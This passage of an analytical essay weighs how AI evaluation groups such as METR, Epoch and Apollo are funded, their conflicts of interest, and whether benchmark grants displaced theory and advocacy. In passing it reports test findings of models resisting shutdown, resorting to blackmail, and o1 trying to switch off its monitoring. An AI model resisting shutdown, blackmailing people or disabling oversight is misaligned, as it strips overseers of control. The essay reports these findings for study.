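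METR's own account supports him. METR took no payment for its 2026 assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but its need for good relations with them still affected the work. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main conclusions. It also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety. Many careful authors would drop a claim they couldn't defend, but the missing comparisons are a bigger loss because a regulator or donor would want to know which company is the least careful.

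Payment can still do harm despite Kaufman's argument, because it adds to the pressure of needing access. If OpenAI stopped working with both groups, METR would lose access to the models, and SecureBio's AI team would lose both access and its fee.

### Donors with a stake

Several of the people behind foundations that fund evaluations have had a financial interest in Anthropic, which sells AI models. Jaan Tallinn led its first large investment round in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt also took part. Moskovitz's fortune pays for most of Coefficient Giving's grants. Holden Karnofsky, who helped found Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, as he has disclosed in his essays.

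METR bans gifts from company employees but not from investors, and it has received money through Tallinn's fund and from Schmidt's foundation. Both men have invested in Anthropic. METR still rejected part of Anthropic's safety case in its May 2026 review, so these donors evidently didn't prevent it from criticising the company. It is harder to know whether they influenced which groups existed to criticise it.

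Critics of this arrangement worry mainly about which work gets funded. They compare it to drug companies paying for doctors' continuing education, where the content can drift towards the sponsor's products even if every lecturer is honest. If Anthropic's staff and investors became the main donors, groups that test models within the company's own safety policy would probably grow while groups that want to stop the company would not, even if nobody ordered it.

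One such critic proposed signs to look for within five years, including that money from Anthropic shares makes up more than 40% of funding for AI safety nonprofits, and that groups recommending binding limits on AI companies grow slowly. These predictions are useful, but nobody seems to have published the current percentage. Anthropic's employees also disagree with one another, and some may well fund the company's opponents.

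Personal ties are easier to identify. The 2023 call disclosed that Ajeya Cotra was married to the founder of METR's former parent body, a tie that had kept METR from applying. Open Philanthropy still told applicants that most tasks compatible with METR's technical standard would be eligible, and it pointed them to METR's software. This advice was sensible, since the standard was free and the British government's institute was already using it, but it also helped METR's format spread, a benefit that a rule about grants doesn't cover. In a field this small, excluding everyone with a connection would leave very few people who understood the work.

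### What would help

METR's main protection is having many donors. An evaluator can risk offending a donor who provides 5% of its budget, but not one who provides 90%. Epoch AI is close to the second position. It lists about $50 million in donations with published amounts since 2022, roughly 96% of it from Coefficient Giving. Coefficient's true share of Epoch's funding is lower, because the list omits small gifts and gives no prices for commercial work. Epoch's contracts with AI companies are awkward, but they reduce its dependence on a single foundation.

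The number of donors matters less if they all have the same interests. A hundred Anthropic employees, each giving 1% of an evaluator's budget, would look like a diverse base of support but could all lose money on the same day. Epoch has created a similar problem for itself by investing part of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks. It argues that the gains would give it more to spend in the futures in which its work matters most. That is reasonable as financial planning, but Epoch also tells the public how fast AI is advancing, and its investments gain value when investors believe progress is fast.

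A firewall such as SecureBio's works when an organisation has two separate lines of work and the money goes to the one that doesn't judge the donor. It can't help a group that only evaluates models, for which it matters more whether a funder has any say over publication. On that point, SecureBio's terms with the OpenAI Foundation are better than those of the 2025 laboratory trial of AI help for beginners, which the companies' industry body helped to fund while holding a seat on the board that authorised publication.

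Disclosing conflicts of interest is easy, and Epoch lost the trust of some of the mathematicians who wrote its problems mostly because it hadn't done so. Epoch now publishes the names of its larger donors and clients, and METR promises to disclose in its assessments any conflict that it can't remove. Disclosure helps readers judge how sceptical to be, but it doesn't replace the missing information. For example, METR admitted that it left out unflattering claims, but readers still don't know what those claims were.

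Kaufman would prefer that governments require companies to give evaluators access, which the European Commission can now do in some circumstances. A company then couldn't punish a critical evaluator by withholding its next model. He expects such a system to come with official rules on payments, recusals and firewalls, and he doubts they would have prohibited the OpenAI Foundation's grant. In the meantime, he supports adopting similar rules voluntarily.

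Compulsory access would not be enough if companies could still choose their evaluators, because they could pick the most accommodating one that met the legal standard. Financial auditing and credit ratings have long had this problem, since the firm being examined usually hires and pays the examiner. A regulator could avoid it by assigning evaluators itself and paying them from a levy on the companies. The Commission's tender partly follows this design, because officials chose the contractors and public money pays them. Until governments go further, even evaluators that refuse company money will depend on the companies for access to models.

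## Did the money displace broader work?

Critics say that Open Philanthropy's enthusiasm for tests left too little money for research on making AI systems safe, drew researchers away from harder problems and gave politicians a reason to delay laws. The evidence that other research lost funding is weak, because the foundation could have spent more than it did. The critics have a better case about staff time, because very few people at the foundation handled technical safety grants in 2023, and their next big project was a call for benchmarks.

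Displacement is the support that other work would have received without the evaluation grants, minus the support it did receive. If research on the inner workings of models would have received $30 million in a given year without the grants but received $20 million, the displacement was $10 million. The figure can be negative if evaluations attracted donors or staff who then supported other work.

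Nobody can observe what would have happened without the grants. Cotra's survey before the 2023 call doesn't help, because she told people to ignore other uses of the money and her time. The best anyone can do is check whether other work shrank as evaluations grew, and what was limiting it. If a foundation's budget is fixed, every dollar it spends on evaluations comes out of something else. If it has more money than good proposals, evaluations displace other work only when staff would have used the time to find better proposals.

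### Did other technical grants shrink?

The critics' main evidence about money is an outside analyst's classification of Open Philanthropy's grants, posted online in 2024. The analyst took the public list of grants, kept those filed under risks from advanced AI, removed the policy grants and sorted the rest by subject. Evaluations and benchmarks made up about $19 million, or 68%, of the $28 million in technical safety grants listed for 2024. Other technical grants fell from $62 million in 2022 to $43 million in 2023, and the analyst projected $11 million for all of 2024, a drop of 83% in two years.

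The analyst spent only a few hours on this and sorted most grants by their names, so some are probably in the wrong category. A bigger problem is that the analyst made the projection before the year was over. Berger (2025) reported in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* that the foundation had committed roughly $50 million to technical safety research in 2024 and spent about $25 million on benchmarks. If the benchmark money is part of the total, as seems likely, about $25 million went to everything else, more than twice the analyst's projection. Berger also warned that the database leaves out most of the money the foundation directs for donors other than Good Ventures.

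The $62 million starting figure for 2022 is also doubtful. In October 2023 the foundation's technical safety team estimated its 2022 grants at about $25 million. The analyst had counted every AI grant that wasn't about policy, so the $62 million probably includes training and fieldbuilding grants from other teams. By the foundation's rough figures, other technical research received about as much in 2024 as all technical research did in 2022.

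That is far from an 83% cut, but funding for other technical research did not grow. Technical giving doubled in two years, and benchmarks account for the whole increase.

The classification also can't show whether hazard-specific grants displaced general ones. The analyst classed work such as interpretability, robustness and theory as "direct", and evaluations as "investment", along with fieldbuilding and training. The analyst found that most of the money went to "investment", but that category includes both evaluations and much of the general-capacity work they are supposed to have displaced.

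The share that went to evaluations depends heavily on what one divides by.

| Evaluation money | Divided by | Share |
|---|---|---|
| $25 million, the whole 2023 call | $168 million for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 (Coefficient Giving) | 15% |
| $25 million, the whole 2023 call | About $50 million for technical safety research in 2024 (Berger) | 50% |
| About $19 million, from the public database | $28 million in technical grants listed for part of 2024 (the outside analyst) | 68% |

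The $25 million and the $168 million aren't exactly comparable. The larger figure covers a calendar year, while the 2023 call opened that November and, according to Open Philanthropy, closed on July 26, 2024. Good Ventures' *Algorithmic Research Group* (2024) dates one of its grants to August, after the call had closed. The foundation has since revised some amounts, including one in June 2025, according to Good Ventures' *Harmony Intelligence* (2024). The $25 million also leaves out evaluators funded in other ways. Adding the 2024 general support for Apollo and Palisade would raise the share from 15% to about 17%.

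Half is the fairest of these figures for judging the critics' complaint, which is about technical research. The 15% is right for a donor who wants to know what share of the foundation's AI safety work outside policy went to evaluations, which were never most of the portfolio.

### What held the other grants back

Berger wrote that the foundation had spent too slowly on technical safety and was now "playing catchup". He attributed this to difficulty hiring qualified senior staff and disappointing results from earlier technical grants. The foundation had also been slow to notice that better AI models were making such research more useful. None of these explanations involves benchmarks using up the budget.

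Peter Favaloro, who built up the foundation's technical safety team, also blamed a shortage of grantmakers. But he added that when the foundation looked for opportunities it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent technical projects ready to fund.

If both men are right, the benchmark grants took little money from other research, because the foundation had money it wasn't spending. They did take staff time, and until October 2023 Cotra was the only person at the foundation working mainly on technical safety. She said then that her team hadn't been able to open applications or get to know academics who might do the work. A month later the team opened applications for benchmarks and for studies of AI's effects. A call for technical safety research in general, worth at least $40 million, was open by March 2025, sixteen months after the benchmark call.

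This order is the best evidence of displacement. Such a small team could run only a limited number of calls, and it ran the benchmark call early. The shortage of good projects that Favaloro saw may partly be a result of that choice, because a foundation that hasn't met the relevant academics won't get many of their proposals. If the benchmark call took half the team's effort, and that effort would otherwise have produced other technical grants at the same rate, the displacement would be about $25 million, the same as under a fixed budget. It would be much less if good proposals were as scarce as Favaloro thought.

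The fixed-budget argument is hard to sustain given the foundation's later growth. Another $25 million benchmark call would have been 7% of the $351 million it committed in 2025, and would be at most 2.5% of the $1 billion or more expected in 2026. In early 2025 Berger still described it as an open question whether to advise Good Ventures to spend much faster, so the limit on spending was partly a choice, and the foundation later changed it.

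Money that arrives in 2026 doesn't fully make up for money that didn't arrive in 2024. Coefficient Giving makes this argument to explain its hurry. Organisations need time to hire and plan, so a dollar now is worth more to them than a dollar in two years. A theory group that could have started in 2024 but had to wait until 2026 has lost two years, however large its eventual grant.

Coefficient Giving says staff time is still the main limit on what it can do, though each grant now takes less of it. A typical grant needs active sign-off from only one person besides the lead investigator. Funding any one benchmark therefore probably displaces less other work now than it did in 2023.

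### Where the researchers went

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates how many people work full-time on AI safety at each organisation. Technical staff roughly doubled, from about 300 in 2022 to 600 in 2025. Of those 600, 100 worked at three organisations that the analysis counts as evaluators: the UK's AI Security Institute (50), METR (31) and Apollo Research (19).

Far fewer people worked on theory. The same list has eight people still working in agent foundations, the mathematical study of what goal-directed systems are and how they reason, and four more at the Alignment Research Center. METR, which left that centre in 2023, was nearly eight times as large by 2025.

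These numbers are consistent with the critics' view but don't show that evaluations caused the pattern. They are intuitive guesses based on staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work, and one commenter suspected that the true totals were 50% to 100% higher. They also don't record what anyone worked on before. Half of the hundred evaluators work for the British government, so philanthropists don't pay them, though the institute may have hired people who would otherwise have done other research.

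The largest loss of theorists on the list seems to have had little to do with evaluations. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety groups, had about ten people working on agent foundations until that work ended in 2024. It is now listed as an advocacy organisation with five staff.

Much of what the field calls evaluation isn't dangerous-capability testing. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) lists 183 papers under evaluations. Only 56 of them come under general capabilities, autonomy, weapons of mass destruction or self-replication, and six of those are about weapons. Another 57 are about attacking models to see what they do, and many of the rest are about deception, scheming and models that recognise when they are being tested. Arb Research, which compiled the review, says it mostly captures work that is easy to write up, so it tends to undercount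 theory.

Some critics say that people who would rather work on theory take other jobs because those are the jobs on offer. One critic had recently met two people who had more or less burned out this way, though two cases are thin evidence. The same critic thought that the foundation's size leads others to assume that it has technical research covered. The complaint was also about the foundation's preference for experiments in general, especially those that academics can do with quick feedback, and evaluations are only some of those experiments.

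MATS Research, which trains AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. It found that very selective hiring was keeping promising candidates out of the field. An evaluator that hires a junior researcher may therefore be taking someone who would otherwise have had no job in AI safety. Hiring experienced people probably takes more from other safety work, because they could have led a team elsewhere. But METR says its main competitors for them are AI companies with much higher pay.

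### Do funders reward what they can see?

*The Field of AI Alignment* explains the shortage of theory without appealing to anyone's motives. Its main example is two new researchers. Alice spends a few months on a hard problem, how to get a model to reveal what it knows, sees that she is making no progress and switches to policy work. Bob spends the same months on an easier problem and gets results, so he continues and funders keep paying him. Over time the field fills up with people like Bob, whether or not their problems matter.

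A benchmark suits this process well because a funder can see whether it exists and whether anyone uses it. One sceptic of evaluations has speculated that funders like them for this reason, since theoretical work may produce nothing and policy work may not change any policy. The sceptic added that AI companies like evaluations, so a funder who pays for one can expect companies to use it and can stay on good terms with them.

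There is some evidence, though weak, that the funder wanted to please AI companies. When Berger reported on the benchmark grants, he cited the benchmarks' use by OpenAI, Anthropic, and the American and British governments as a mark of success. But the grants were meant to produce benchmarks that people would use, so a funder with no wish to please anyone would have cited this too. The 2025 call also suggested bounties for beating companies' own reported scores, which a funder trying to stay on good terms with them would be unlikely to do.

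The foundation's recent choices don't fit the theory well. Its largest AI safety grant, to Geoffrey Irving's Resolution, is for alignment research, where results are much harder to predict. Coefficient Giving also approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to start an institute that encourages leading mathematicians to work on AI safety, 12 days after the first conversation. Perhaps the foundation's preferences have changed since 2023, or it always wanted such projects and couldn't find them.

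*The Field of AI Alignment* itself gives a reason to doubt that the benchmark money could have bought much theory. It blames most of the problem on recruitment, because student clubs supply most newcomers and few of those have the technical background needed to make headway on the hardest questions, roughly that of a physicist with a doctorate. If that is right, a donor who moved $25 million from benchmarks to theory in 2024 would mostly have found the same shortage of people. A reviewer of the essay also argued that much of what it criticises is sensible, because researchers should prefer problems they can make progress on. That defence works better for research on safety techniques than for evaluations. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) called evaluations "a barometer for risk" and listed no alignment problem they could help solve.

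### Did evaluations take effort from passing laws?

*How the flagship project of the AI Safety Community ended up helping AI Corporations* argues that evaluations have taken effort away from the field's political work. Its author advises ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, and openly recommends the group as a better use of donors' money.

The argument starts from Apollo Research's published account of how its work would reduce risk, which assumed that regulations would require independent audits and action after a worrying result. The author replies that no such regulations exist, so when an evaluator finds a dangerous capability, nobody has to act. The author also argues that evaluators meanwhile absorb money and talent that could have gone into campaigning for those regulations.

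The author adds that evaluations put the burden of proof on the wrong side. If leading experts warn that AI could kill everyone, companies should have to show that their research won't. Evaluators let companies carry on until an outsider proves that a particular model is dangerous, while admitting that their own tests can't establish that a model is safe.

One commenter replied that a law constraining companies needs someone to enforce it, and that if competent evaluators already exist, a legislature only has to make companies work with them. Another called it a chicken-and-egg problem, because it is hard to pass a rule before anyone has worked out the technical details. Lawmakers could create a powerful agency and let it work out the details later, but that takes more political will. A third pointed to American drug regulation, where earlier rules had already laid the groundwork when, in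 1962, a public outcry over a disaster led to the Food and Drug Administration getting the power to demand proof that drugs were safe and effective.

The same commenter said that the essay was simply wrong about regulation and listed laws in the EU, California, New York, Texas and South Korea. According to Arb Research's review, all five of the large American developers it covers are subject to California's SB 53, and four have obligations under the European code of practice.

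The European code and the Illinois audit law partly answer the essay, because they show that Apollo was right to expect rules to require some outside scrutiny. Apollo was less right to expect action to follow, since no score obliges the European Commission to restrict a model. The essay's claim that outside evaluators had never forced a company to hold back a model still seems true.

The commenter also believed that evaluators had often been instrumental in getting these laws passed, but gave no example. There is better evidence that evaluators help governments carry out laws. The European Commission was able to hire SecureBio and FAR.AI before its enforcement powers began only because such groups already existed.

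The author is right about how the burden of proof was applied to companies in 2023, but evaluations have since become part of a different arrangement. In Anthropic's risk reports, for example, the company has to make the case for safety and METR checks it, though there is no penalty if the case fails.

It is also doubtful that more campaigning would have produced stronger laws in these years. According to Berger, politicians lost interest in AI safety in 2024 and a well-organised lobby formed against regulating AI. He cited the veto of SB 1047 in California and the US Senate's much-discussed forums on AI, which had led to no meaningful legislation. He wondered whether safety advocates had provoked some of the opposition by overreaching. More advocates might have won some of these fights or made the backlash worse.

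The field kept hiring for policy while evaluations grew. The 2025 headcount lists about 500 non-technical staff, up from 100 in 2022, though it also covers more organisations. But few of these people campaign. The groups it lists as advocacy had about 79 people, fewer than the three evaluators. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, had 40, more than METR. Another critic estimated that AI safety grantmaking teams have four academic-minded people for every political advocate, and blamed this for the shortage of campaigners. On that account, policy research displaced campaigning at least as much as evaluations did.

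The critic from ControlAI also relies on test results. The critic says the group's campaigning now tends to use a Palisade Research report on models that resist being shut down and Anthropic's finding that models sometimes resort to blackmail. Open Philanthropy had given Palisade about $3.5 million by then. One commenter thought that all the money for METR and Apollo would have been better spent on Palisade or something similar. That is a serious objection to donors' choice of tests, but hardly to testing itself.

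Another worry is that an honest evaluation can make people less concerned. One commenter argued that a policymaker who hears that a model can't yet cause a catastrophe will relax and later regret it. Concern can fall this way, as when forecasters' median estimate of the risk of a man-made epidemic fell slightly after the laboratory trial. The commenter suggested that sharing mostly the alarming results might be more cooperative, but admitted that this was not a solid basis for decisions. It would be a bad one, because people would soon stop believing alarming results from an evaluator known to hold back reassuring ones.

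### Leicht's four worries

Leicht wants evaluations to be a basis for AI policy, so his criticism is about how they could lose that role. He worries, among other things, that evaluators share funders with groups that lobby for evaluations. He wants evaluators to become ordinary businesses with no stake in policy, with governments or civil society groups deciding what they test. Apollo has partly done this by becoming a for-profit company, though it still briefs officials on evaluation-based policies.

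He also thinks the incentives favour the wrong tests. Journalists want to hear that a model can do something frightening, and doing it in 1% of runs makes almost as good a headline as doing it in 50%. Developers don't always mind, because a model that is dangerously good at hacking or planning sounds like a powerful product. As a result, dramatic demonstrations get more attention than careful work on how often models misbehave. Some of the money and publicity that evaluations attract may displace better evaluations.

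Leicht's third worry is that people interpret results to fit what they already believe. When testers report that a model schemed under certain conditions, worried readers focus on the scheming and sceptics focus on the conditions the testers set up. In Apollo's test of o1, for example, the model tried to switch off its monitoring under pressure that Apollo had created. A law banning models that scheme would start an argument over whether this counted. Leicht suggests putting more weight on how models tend to behave, and explaining how much extra harm a dangerous skill would make possible.

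Leicht's last worry is that people will get used to ignoring alarming results. He argues that if current models are seriously dangerous, evaluators should be demanding that companies stop. He believes the results only show where the technology is heading, so the drama around them is overblown and will damage evaluators' credibility later. He imagines a future debate in which an opponent of regulation points out that evaluators worried about o1 and no disaster followed. In that case, today's tests would displace later work by using up the attention that a later warning will need.

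Leicht proposes that someone should turn each set of results into a clear recommendation, ranging from unrestricted release to no release, and say whether the concern is the present model or the trend. Some evaluators have since moved in that direction. Apollo advised against deploying an early version of Claude Opus 4, and METR now gives an overall judgement of risk in its main assessments. These judgements can be checked later, but they don't yet make companies or governments respond, so Leicht's point about inaction still stands.

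### Donors and staff from outside the field

Evaluations also brought in money that other AI safety work would probably never have received. Without Canary, the Audacious Project's $38 million would more likely have gone to a cause such as school meals or coral reef conservation than to agent foundations research. The award displaced other AI safety work only if another group in the field would otherwise have won it, and there is no sign that one would have.

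Evaluations also gave people a way into the field. Berger describes a taskforce of experienced software engineers, run by the charity Arcadia Impact, that designs tests for the UK's AI Security Institute and builds the infrastructure for them. Many of these engineers would have been less useful to a group doing mathematical theory. The grant came from Open Philanthropy's team for building general capacity, not its technical team, so in this case money meant to strengthen the whole field paid for evaluations.

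There is less sign that the benchmark grants turned professors into safety researchers. Of the academics who led them, He He at New York University appears in the 2025 headcount, but is listed there as having a group that had worked on safety since 2021. Percy Liang, Daniel Kang, Graham Neubig and Karthik Narasimhan don't appear. The list is one person's judgement and may have missed them, but if the call had drawn many academics into the field, some of them should be on it.

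The British institute has grown beyond testing. Arb Research lists it among the funders of work on removing dangerous knowledge from models, and among the groups studying how to get useful work out of untrusted models. Irving was its chief scientist before he started his alignment organisation. He had led research teams before joining the institute, so evaluations didn't bring him into the field. He kept publishing alignment research while he was there, including a 2025 paper on using debates between AI systems to help people supervise them, which weakens the case for counting those years as a loss to alignment research.
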